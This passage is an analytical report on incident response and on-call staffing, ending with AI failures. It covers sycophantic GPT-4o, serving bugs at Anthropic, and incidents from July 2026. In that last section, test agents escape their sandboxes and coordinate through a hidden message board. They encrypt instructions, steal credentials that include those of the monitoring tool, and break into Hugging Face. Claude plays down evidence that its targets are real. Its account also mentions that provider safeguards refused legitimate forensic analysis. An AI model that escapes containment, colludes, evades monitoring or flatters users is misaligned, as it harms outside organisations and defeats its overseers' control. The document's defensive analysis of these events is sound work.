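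Plant owners later wanted to merge the post with that of a senior operator, and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards supported giving them the option. Two of its members disagreed about the merits in ACRS (1984). Jesse Ebersole opposed the merger because it would remove an independent observer. He cited an airliner's crash into the 14th Street bridge in Washington, which he thought a third person in the cockpit with a different perspective would have prevented. But he admitted that some inexperienced advisors might do more harm than good.

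David Ward thought the supervisor should have the engineering knowledge himself, because the supervisor also had the authority to use it. Ward did not want another engineer acting as a "back-seat driver" in an emergency. For deeper technical help, he preferred an engineering organisation on site that was always on call.

Neither man offered data on how plants with and without a separate advisor had performed. Ebersole's argument seems stronger for unexpected failures, because a supervisor with an engineering degree can still become attached to his own diagnosis. Ward's on-call engineers would help too, but they would arrive after the first decisions. The NRC allowed both arrangements in 1986.

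Even a separate advisor was not always available to advise. According to the NRC's *Issue 175*, some plants also had the advisor lead the fire brigade or relay information during an emergency. These plants had filled each post on paper, but one person cannot fight a fire and assess a reactor at the same time. At 20 of the 79 sites with a dedicated advisor, she was only on call, and NRC staff doubted that she would know enough about the plant's current state.

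Similarly, the rules set a minimum number of licensed operators but did not cover everyone else an emergency might need. In an industry survey, every plant owner who responded judged its staffing adequate when tested against two past incidents. But the NRC's own survey found that operators at some plants worried about having enough people for certain complex events. A later study, based on visits to seven plants, found that the owners had no systematic method for deciding how many people they needed, although such methods existed. The NRC decided there was too little evidence to justify new requirements.

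New reactor designs have reopened the question. In *Perspective on an Independent Shift Technical Advisor*, the engineer Dennis Bley accepted dropping that post at plants of NuScale's design, but only with the systems and working practices NuScale had proposed. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that a new American licensing route lets developers set the number of licensed operators by analysis. This could be better than a fixed minimum, but an analyst has to choose which accidents to analyse, so a plant could still have too few people for an accident nobody thought of.

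### Google's limits on being on call

Software companies usually keep people on call instead of at the controls, so they also have to decide how often to disturb them. According to Google's *Being On-Call*, the engineers who keep its main services running should spend at least half their time on engineering projects and no more than a quarter on call. A primary and a secondary engineer are on call at any time. If each takes at most one week in four, a team at a single site needs at least eight people.

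Google suggests at least six people at each site if two sites share the work, or 12 in total. With the four extra people, each site can cover the other's night, so the company can avoid night shifts, which are bad for health. However, the sites have to coordinate more.

Google also limits each 12-hour shift to two incidents. It found that an incident takes six hours on average, including the investigation, repair, postmortem and fixes for the underlying bugs. Because incidents come in bunches, a team can stay under the limit only if a typical shift has none.

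Too little on-call work is also a problem, because engineers lose touch with the system and may not discover what they have forgotten until an incident. Google therefore wants everyone to be on call at least once or twice a quarter. With two on-call posts and week-long turns, a 13-week quarter provides 26 turns, so a team can have at most 26 people if everyone is to get one turn, or 13 if everyone is to get two.

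These numbers come from one company's practice rather than from experiments. The six-hour average is based on Google's experience, but the 25% limit is a choice about how engineers should spend their time. Google's *On-Call Rotations with Andrew Widdowson (APW)* describes the limit on incidents per shift as part of the company's culture and not necessarily right for everyone. A hospital or a smaller company might reasonably choose other limits. The reasons for the limits apply to other organizations better than the numbers do. An incident creates hours of work after the service has recovered, and people need both rest and practice.

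### Specialists, spare capacity and handovers

A specialist can repair a part that nobody else understands, but it is hard to predict which specialist an unexpected failure will require. Suppose a service has 20 parts and the company wants a specialist in each on call at all times. If nobody may be on call more than a quarter of the time, it needs at least four specialists per part, or 80 people. Keeping two generalists on call under the same limit would take only eight people.

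It therefore makes sense for generalists to respond first, since they can recognise trouble, use generic mitigations and, in many cases, reach a safe state. They also need a current list of who knows what, including people who no longer work on the equipment, like the man who helped find the inlet at Fukushima Daiichi. Where a failure can do irreversible harm within minutes, as in an operating room, the specialist must already be present.

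The number of events per shift is a poor test of whether people kept for rare and severe failures are needed, just as a week without fires doesn't show that a fire station is overstaffed. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, which also describes Google's methods, uses this test when it calls it a waste of engineers' time to keep them on call if they consistently get fewer than one event per shift. It is better to give people on standby work that they can drop at once, as the support group did. The shift technical advisor's study of operating experience is a particularly good example, because it also prepares her for the next accident.

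Long shifts make people tired, but short ones mean more handovers, and each handover can lose information. People going off shift may forget to mention some of the explanations they have ruled out, the changes they have half finished or the readings they distrust. A 24-hour failure needs one handover with 12-hour shifts and two with eight-hour shifts. The AWS outage lasted 14.5 hours, so even 12-hour shifts would have required a handover.

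One compromise is to change half the crew at a time. If two people work 12-hour shifts that start six hours apart, each newcomer joins a colleague who has been there for six hours. A short handover checklist should also help, even in an unforeseen failure, because the outgoing crew can list what it has tried and what remains unfinished without knowing the cause.

### How many people a rota needs

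Suppose a company wants two people on call at all times and two more on standby for failures that need extra help. Each turn lasts a week. After holidays, sickness and training, each person works 44 weeks a year and spends at most a quarter of those weeks on call or standby, so each person can take 11 turns a year.

| Arrangement | Turns to fill per year | People required |
|---|---|---|
| Two on call, no surge cover | 104 | 10 |
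| Two on call and two on standby | 208 | 19 |
| Two on call, with the standby pair shared equally by three teams | About 139 per team | 13 per team |

The figure in the first row is higher than Google's minimum of eight because it allows for absences. Surge cover almost doubles the number of people required. If the three teams share it, each needs six fewer people, provided that they seldom need surge cover at the same time.

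The results depend heavily on the limit. If people could be on call or standby for a third of their working weeks, each could take 14 turns, and 15 people would be enough to keep two on call and two on standby. But more of them would probably leave, as happened in the support group.

Long failures are the hardest to staff. One that keeps four people busy for 24 hours requires eight people working 12-hour shifts. A company with 19 people on its rota has about 16 at work in an average week, so it can find a second crew fairly easily. If it has only ten on the rota, eight or nine are at work, and nearly all of them would have to respond when called.

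The calculation also assumes that people on call can sleep and do other work. If two people must instead be at the controls day and night, the company has to fill 17,520 hours a year. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 44 weeks a year provides 1,760 hours. The two posts therefore need 10 full-time people with no other duties, or 11 if each 12-hour shift overlaps the next by half an hour.

The number of posts is still a guess. A company could refine that guess by staging an unfamiliar fault, along with calls from customers and managers, and counting the urgent tasks that nobody is free to do.

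## What changes when the failed system is an AI model?

An AI model can fail in its serving system or in its behaviour. The serving system is the machines and programs that receive a user's request, run the model and send back the answer. When it fails, users get errors or long waits. The model's behaviour is the content of its answers and, if it is an agent, the actions it takes. Behaviour depends mainly on the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions for each conversation). When behaviour fails, users may get quick, fluent answers that are wrong or harmful.

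### Failures of the serving system

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* covers all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. Engineers assigned each incident a single cause.

| Category | Share of incidents | Common examples |
|---|---|---|
| The engine that runs the model | 60% | Timeouts, exhausted memory or processors, crashes |
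| Infrastructure | 20% | Badly configured deployments, faulty machines |
| Model configuration | 16% | Missing or incorrect labels on requests |
| Operations | 4% | Trouble during releases, badly set alerts |

In 48% of incidents, the engineers only watched while the fault cleared. They corrected code or configuration in 28%, added capacity in 10%, restarted machines in 9% and redirected traffic in 4%. Monitoring detected 74% of the incidents before customers reported them, but a quarter of the incidents in April still lasted more than 32 hours.

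These are ordinary problems of a large software service, and most of the remedies require no understanding of the model. The study could hardly have found other kinds of failure, because each of its 156 incidents has an error code, and a server that delivers a wrong answer on time normally reports success. In one of the paper's examples, a model produced garbled speech output, which caused errors because other programs could not read it. Those programs would have accepted output that was readable but false.

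The study also covers only one company and three months, and the engineers classified incidents in their own service. When an incident had several causes, they counted the one that came first in its summary.

### Five differences for responders

Failures of behaviour differ from the failures in other industries in ways that affect the response:

- The service can look healthy while the model is failing. Error rates and response times measure whether answers arrive, not whether they are any good.
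- The same weights serve all users at once. When the stabiliser jammed on Alaska Airlines flight 261, other aircraft flew on normally. A fault in a model's weights is in every copy, so a spare copy is no protection.
- People can rarely find and repair a cause inside the model within hours. No single line of code makes a model flatter its users. To change such a tendency, the developer usually has to train the model further and test it again, and the new training may introduce other faults.
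- An agent can keep acting during the response, which became a practical problem in July 2026. It may be changing files or sending messages while people discuss what to do, and programs it has started may go on running after it stops.
- Earlier versions may share the fault. A rollback works if the latest update introduced the problem, but not if the problem comes from training data that both versions learned from.

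The second difference also changes which generic mitigations are useful. In the Microsoft study, 96% of incidents affected a single endpoint, the network address through which customers reach a model. Engineers could sometimes send the traffic to a healthy endpoint instead. This doesn't help if the fault is in the weights, because the other endpoint gives the same bad answers.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) provides some evidence on how often the first difference matters. Bajaj collected public incidents and called one silent if people discovered it only through an audit, complaint or manual review, weeks or months later. Of the 36 incidents Bajaj could verify, 53% were silent. This is probably not the rate for AI failures in general. Many of the incidents come from court documents and regulatory filings, and a fault that monitoring catches within minutes seldom ends up in court. The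 incidents in one of Bajaj's categories are also silent by definition. On the other hand, the collection can't include failures that nobody has noticed yet.

Bajaj also distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from those that people miss because they are not measuring the right thing. In a study that Bajaj cites, a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five checks while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Measuring variety would have revealed the problem.

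### OpenAI and the sycophantic update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a warning before the release. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of those users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

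OpenAI's staff had discussed the danger of sycophancy for some time. The former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models had an entire section against it. But the release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

OpenAI monitored early use of the update for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, which they say quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, they began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days, and engineers first acted about three days in.

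The engineers acted before they understood the cause, and several days later OpenAI still had only an early assessment. During training, a developer scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score that had been limiting sycophancy, which is an example of what Perrow calls a complex interaction.

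The explanation also suggests why the trial with users was such a poor check. OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on those ratings. The design, procedures and training at Three Mile Island had a similar weakness.

The GPT-4o rollback worked because the previous version was better, but that version may also have been sycophantic. If staff had been discussing the model's sycophancy for a while, earlier versions probably had a milder form of it. Before a rollback, responders can test the old version for the fault by sending it the requests that caused trouble and reading its answers.

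### Anthropic and the three overlapping faults

Users of Claude, Anthropic's model, began complaining of worse answers in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes what looked like a failure of behaviour to three separate faults in the serving system.

The earliest fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. From 25 August, a bad configuration occasionally made models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or make obvious mistakes in code.

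An earlier workaround had hidden the last fault. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, a word or part of a word, and then draws one. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for one type of chip sometimes dropped the most probable token, and engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they corrected what they took to be the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. The removal exposed a bug that sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong ones. The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

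| Fault | Began (2025) | First remedy | Days until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April | New system prompt, then a rollback | 3 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Corrected routing, 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 25 August | Rollback, 2 September | 8 |
| Wrong tokens from the shortcut | 26 August | Rollback for one model, 4 September | 9 |

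Anthropic did not start investigating until late August because the early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual ones. Its tests did not show the problem either, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The routing fault was also hard to detect because it initially affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If a model normally gets 80% of test questions right, failing every misrouted question would lower its score by only about 0.64 percentage points. With 1,000 randomly chosen questions, chance alone would typically move the score by about 1.3 points.

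On 29 August, a change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the routing fault much worse. Complaints jumped, but the engineers did not immediately connect them with such a routine change. The company at first disclosed that the fault had affected "a small percentage" of requests (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none, and their reports seemed contradictory.

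Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis, because they limit when engineers may read users' conversations. The evidence of a bad answer is often a private conversation, whereas a flight recorder holds little that the airline would mind investigators seeing.

The engineers rolled back the change that had caused the wrong tokens, including on Sonnet 4, where they had been unable to reproduce the bug. This fits Hochstein's observation that responders undo changes on weak evidence. The engineers also replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, accepting a slight loss of efficiency. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) marked the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the routing fault began.

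Anthropic could not tell from bad answers alone whether the fault was in the weights or in the serving system. One way to find out is to run the same weights on different equipment. Two of the three faults did not affect Claude on other companies' cloud platforms, for example. If only one installation gives bad answers, the fault is probably in the serving system, and engineers can repair it without retraining the model.

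Both accounts come from the developers themselves. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's account to a good outage postmortem, and OpenAI does admit an embarrassing decision in it. Still, readers have to trust each company about what its staff knew and when.

### When automation hinders the people responding

An agent is harder to deal with than a chatbot because it keeps acting while people try to respond. Pilots have long had a similar problem with cockpit automation. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. The re-analysis traced how the automation's actions, the crew's understanding and the real situation diverged.

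Their first finding is that automation can interfere with the crew's work, for example by counteracting or overruling the pilots' actions. It can also hide another system's fault by compensating for it, until the aircraft is in an unusual state that is harder to recover from. Claude's ability to recover from its mistakes had a similar effect on Anthropic's tests.

Rayo and colleagues also found that automatic safeguards can themselves fail. A missed warning delays the diagnosis, and a false one can lead the crew to act inappropriately. AWS had this problem when its automatic traffic shift removed healthy equipment. An AI developer that uses one model to monitor another could have the same problem.

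The third finding is that links between automated systems can spread a fault or make supposedly separate backups fail together. This applies strongly to AI models, because a monitoring model with the same weights as the agent may well have the same blind spot.

Pilots had more trouble diagnosing a misbehaving system as the automation became more complex, because the signs were ambiguous or lost among other alerts. They also struggled to keep track of which system controlled what. They could not see some changes, and control could return to them late and abruptly. An engineer who takes over from an AI agent may face the same problems, since she has to find out what it has changed and what it was about to do. Woods proposes displays that show people what each piece of software will do next.

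The time available limited what crews could do, and a misbehaving system could speed events up. An AI agent that works faster than people can read is likely to leave them even less time to respond.

Woods connects such problems to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which do what would be right if their model of the world were correct and cannot detect when it isn't. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) similarly points out that automation can work as designed and still lead to a safety event. So even when the software has no fault, responders can't assume the agent is safe to leave running.

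Eighteen events cannot show how often automation hinders people, and the findings, as Woods lists them, cover harm much more than help. *Aircraft automation and human performance* (Hörhager, 2025) analyses 496 incident reports and gives a more balanced picture. Pilots mostly rate automation positively and accident rates are falling, but in critical situations automation can add to pilots' workload and reduce their awareness of the situation.

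The comparison with cockpits is also limited by scale. A pilot can usually disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. Staff may be able to take over the work of a few agents in the same way, but they can't take over millions of conversations.

### Which findings carry over

Checklists should help AI developers as they helped surgical teams, but with a smaller part of the response. In the surgical trial, the patient was obviously in trouble. OpenAI and Anthropic lost much of their time before they recognized the emergency, and a checklist can't help until someone opens it. It would be more useful once they knew, for example to make sure that a rollback reaches every platform.

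Symptom-based procedures carry over well to the system that serves the model, where instruments show errors and delays. They are harder to write for the model's behaviour, because nobody has a short list of safe conditions for its answers like the one for a reactor. They are more promising for agents, because a developer can specify which machines an agent may reach and which accounts it may use, and can monitor both without understanding why the agent acts as it does.

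The hypothesis that improvisation works better in small, reversible steps may apply even more strongly to AI. Engineers can try a new system prompt on a copy of the model, then on a few users, and withdraw it if it makes things worse. The Alaska pilots had no second aircraft on which to test freeing the stabiliser. A copy is still an imperfect test, because Anthropic's bug could change when engineers turned on their debugging tools. A reversible change can also have permanent effects, since a developer cannot take back advice that someone has already followed.

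Deference to expertise still applies in principle, but is hard to practice when the experts cannot say what is wrong. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position to Klein's lieutenant at the kitchen fire. The company now plans to let such doubts block a release even when measurements look good. That seems sensible, though one correct warning doesn't prove the testers are reliable. OpenAI does not say how often they have had doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. Kahneman and Klein's condition for trusting intuition may not be met, because OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, which gave testers few chances to learn from their mistakes.

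Much of the research on pilots concerns startle and decisions made within seconds. It has little bearing on a fault that lasts for weeks, where the danger is that nobody treats a slow rise in complaints as an emergency. It is more relevant to AI agents, which can do damage quickly.

### Pausing a model

AI developers have one advantage over pilots and reactor operators in that they can pause many models without physical danger. A paused model does not run out of fuel or overheat, and its weights stay the same while people study them. Turning off a chatbot that gives harmful answers usually leaves the developer's system in a safe state.

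Switching off a model may still harm its users. OpenAI says that many people depend on its models in their daily lives and use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Some of them would lose that help in the middle of a crisis, and a company that has built its customer service on the model would have an outage too. These harms are a reason to prefer a rollback when a better version exists, or to switch off only the faulty feature. They also make managers reluctant to pause a model because of a vague suspicion, which may be all they have in the first few days.

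Pausing an agent can create problems in the systems it was working on. If it stops halfway through moving a company's records from one database to another, both databases may be incomplete. Before treating the pause as safe, responders need to know what the agent had started, which of its programs are still running, and who can finish or undo the work.

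## What did the AI incidents of July 2026 show about the response?

The AI incidents that came to light in July 2026 happened during internal tests in which OpenAI and Anthropic were measuring how well their models could attack computer systems. The companies ran the models with fewer safeguards than the public versions. In both companies' tests, agents reached the internet from environments that should have been closed and broke into other organisations' systems.

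### OpenAI before the attack

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent exchanging notes with other agents on an internal service that supplies them with software packages. The company wanted the agents to work separately. The team also saw that agents had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI has not said whom the team told.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. They also found that the agents were using the package service to post messages to each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

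The agents kept using the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. After another alert the next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken administrator-level control. The responders took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July, OpenAI closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the service and told its manufacturer about the flaw. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again. They began breaking into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, on 11 July.

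OpenAI published a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August, the same day as the technical report, and the two differ in places. According to the report, the rebuilt service came online early on 6 July. The post's timeline lists the rebuild under 8 July, the day the agents got out again, which makes the repair appear to have failed sooner than it did. The timeline also omits the alert of 27 June, so someone who read only the post would not learn that on-call staff had looked into the agents' activity and let the run continue. But the post is franker in conceding that some early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, where the report has "could".

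### From the alert to the last shutdown

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a worried customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which he reconstructed from a conference talk by OpenAI, puts this contact under 16 July.)

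At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, just after 5 a.m. in California, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity linked to the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. That was not slow for people investigating an ambiguous alert, but in that time agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

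During the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 places where the agents had left messages. The responders also found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them during its own response, and that OpenAI's package service had turned up in its investigation. OpenAI learned from this reply that its agents were probably the attackers.

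In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had found the activity internally. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* relays a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had no idea what had happened until the attack was over. Both accounts can be true, because the attack on Hugging Face had ended on 13 July and OpenAI's own monitoring found agents misbehaving inside OpenAI on 19 July. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI connected the two.

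Shutting everything down took another nine days. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym and cut most of the research environment's connections to the outside. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models that had driven the attack. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more saved version, which staff had missed because it got little use. OpenAI evidently did not have a complete list of the models' copies, which a developer needs in order to pause a model fully.

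The investigation was also expensive. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing alone had probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million.

### Hugging Face and the models that refused to help

Hugging Face's responders had the more familiar problem of getting an attacker out of their production systems. According to SANS, a security-training organisation, the early probes produced signals that were each too weak to be escalated. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses language models to sort its security alerts, and that linking several signals revealed the break-in. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

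The containment was fairly standard. Staff closed the way in, removed the attacker's access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies because they could not distinguish real malware from code left behind by the agents' test. Rebuilding is a generic mitigation that works without anyone deciding which files are dangerous, provided the copies are clean.

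Finding out what the agents had done required improvisation. The logs held more than 17,000 recorded events, so the responders wanted AI models to analyse them. They first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but the requests were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. By the company's estimate, they did in hours what usually takes days. Running the model on their own machines also kept the attack data, and the passwords in it, inside the company.

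The later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The responders again used open-weight models, this time to decipher most of the instructions the agents had encrypted.

Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before an incident. The advice comes from a single case, but it is sensible because any responders who depend on an outside provider also depend on rules they cannot change during an emergency. OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access to its models, but only after the break-in was over. Improvising may also have been easier for Hugging Face than it would be for others, because its business is hosting open-weight models and it had the machines to run one. A hospital or a small bank that met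 the same refusals would probably need much longer to find a substitute.

### Anthropic's search of its old tests

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, Anthropic's responders began searching 141,006 past test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. They found suspicious records on the first day and immediately stopped all cybersecurity tests. By the next day they had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems.

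Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the internet access to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that built the tests. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

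The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. If staff had read 500 randomly chosen transcripts, they would have had about a 2% chance of seeing one of the six. They could far more easily have checked, before the tests began, whether the test machines could reach the internet. Anthropic acknowledges that such a check, or monitoring the tests as they ran, would have helped.

The search also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had used AI agents to decide which transcripts to examine, partly because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. In August, staff collecting transcripts for outside investigators found a set that the agents had overlooked, which contained the January incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else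 as serious.

Publishing early was reasonable because the affected organisations needed to know. But a quick search is much more reliable for confirming incidents than for ruling out others. In a letter of 2 September, the American congressman Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered his question about whether the three incidents were the only ones, which they were not. He also complained that it had not said whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed odd activity before 23 July.

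Anthropic's explanation changed too. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had repeatedly reasoned that the systems it attacked were part of a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and had played down evidence that the targets were real. It now thinks it relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Stopping the tests to contain the incidents was the right response under either explanation.

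Both companies have since checked whether newer monitoring would have caught their incidents. OpenAI says that its current system, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitoring for the investigation using what it had learned from the incident. If the current system includes those improvements, catching this incident would be easier than catching an unfamiliar failure. Anthropic reports that one set of its new monitors would have missed the incident that worries it most, because the monitors accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that everything was simulated.

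The table compares how long each company took to recognise what had happened.

| Company | First relevant activity | When staff recognised it | Approximate delay | What led them to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July | 5 days at most | Its own monitoring |
| OpenAI | Late May | 20 July | 8 weeks | An internal alert, then Hugging Face's reply |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April | 24 July | 3 months | OpenAI's disclosure |
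| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August or soon after | 7 months | Preparing files for outside investigators |

The comparison is unfair to the developers in one respect. An attack on Hugging Face's production systems is always a problem, but OpenAI and Anthropic had told their models to attack things, so signs of an attack were routine. OpenAI's eight-week delay is also measured from the first sighting of the message board. The delay was nine days if measured from the start of the break-in at Hugging Face.

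### Who wrote the record

Nearly all of this comes from the companies themselves, and some published sooner than others. In late July, Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's new 23-page account with the seven bullet points OpenAI had released alongside it. OpenAI's full report came four weeks later. Even accounts by outsiders can depend on the companies. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, drew partly on a first-hand account from Hugging Face's response team for its briefing on the break-in there. One of the briefing's authors also wrote the SANS article.

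The only outside investigation of OpenAI's agents did not cover the response. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concentrated on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July and excluded OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they could not check it. METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with access to employees and a wide range of transcripts.

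Therefore, nobody outside OpenAI has published an examination of the two decisions that matter most here, the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July. The two readings below are interpretations of OpenAI's timeline and are not based on interviews with the people involved.

### Did a standard repair hide a new kind of failure?

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI's responders took roughly the steps that a good runbook for a compromised service would list: they isolated the service, preserved the evidence, cancelled the credentials, closed the hole and rebuilt. Such a runbook is based on the assumption that the attacker is an outsider who will stay out once the hole is closed, but these attackers were OpenAI's own agents, and the company started more of them the next day.

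Those agents had the same reason to look for a way out as the earlier ones. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident came from that group. Closing one route did not make those tasks solvable. The agents found another previously unknown flaw, so even a perfect repair of the first one would not have stopped them.

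The rebuild also happened to erase the message board, the clearest sign that agents were working together, although a copy of the old storage survived. In the invented payment outage, the responder's restart similarly appeared to work while the real problem continued.

The response of 20 July supports this reading because it was so different. OpenAI blocked the test, cut network connections and then locked away the models. It treated the agents as the source of the trouble, whereas before it had only repaired the service they had damaged.

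However, the repair cannot have hidden the message board from the whole company, since responders had found it more than a week before. The team of 5 July also had evidence of an administrator-level break-in, which is alarming even to someone who doesn't know that agents are cooperating. They may have understood the danger but been too confident in the fix. In that case, the mistake was restarting the tests so soon, and the repair itself hid very little.

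OpenAI might have exposed the problem under either explanation by running a few agents on the same tasks for a day or two, with staff watching for any attempt to reach the outside. Signs of the problem may have appeared early, since the technical report's timeline lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service on 6 July, about 12 hours after it came online.

### Did front-line discretion fail because knowledge was scattered?

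The on-call staff of 27 June, who were close to the system, advised letting the run continue. They may have judged badly because nobody had all the facts, so their advice may not be a point against leaving such decisions to the front line. One team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in May. The on-call staff saw the scanning and the message board in June. The leaders who handled the July outage saw the break-in but were not aware of the message board or its significance.

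If each group knew only its own part, each decision was easier to defend than the overall result. On its own, the scanning could have passed for a test agent that was a little too thorough, and the July break-in for an ordinary security flaw. Together with the observations from May, they would have shown agents repeatedly getting around their restrictions and sharing what they learned. There was a similar problem at Fukushima Daiichi, where the people who could have found the water inlet and the people who needed it did not know about one another.

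A good objection to this reading is that the on-call staff had the knowledge they needed but required too much evidence before stopping the test. They already knew about the scanning, the message board and the use of the package service to reach other parts of the network, which seems enough to justify stopping a test. The run had no customers, so a needless stop would have wasted some computing time and caused a delay. By the rule suggested earlier for systems with a safe state, even a modest suspicion would have been sufficient.

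We should be careful about judging the response in hindsight. Testing agents by having them attack software probably sets off many alerts that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI has not said how many its staff dealt with that month. Anthropic's staff stopped their tests the day they first suspected a problem, but they had just read about OpenAI's agents and knew what to look for.

It is also unclear how much discretion the on-call staff had. OpenAI says the staff "advised" against stopping the run, but doesn't say who made the decision or whether the staff could have stopped it themselves. The company has since written clearer rules about escalation and who may stop a run, so it apparently thinks the old arrangements were part of the problem.

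Stopping that one run might not have prevented the attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from runs that started in July, and the research model behind most of the activity had been trained while the earlier message board was in use. Stopping the run in June would have helped only if it had led someone to ask why agents kept getting out and to find the team that had seen them do it in May. OpenAI has not said whether the on-call staff had already talked to that team. If they had and still advised continuing, scattered knowledge was not the main problem.

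## How should AI developers arrange plans, authority and staff?

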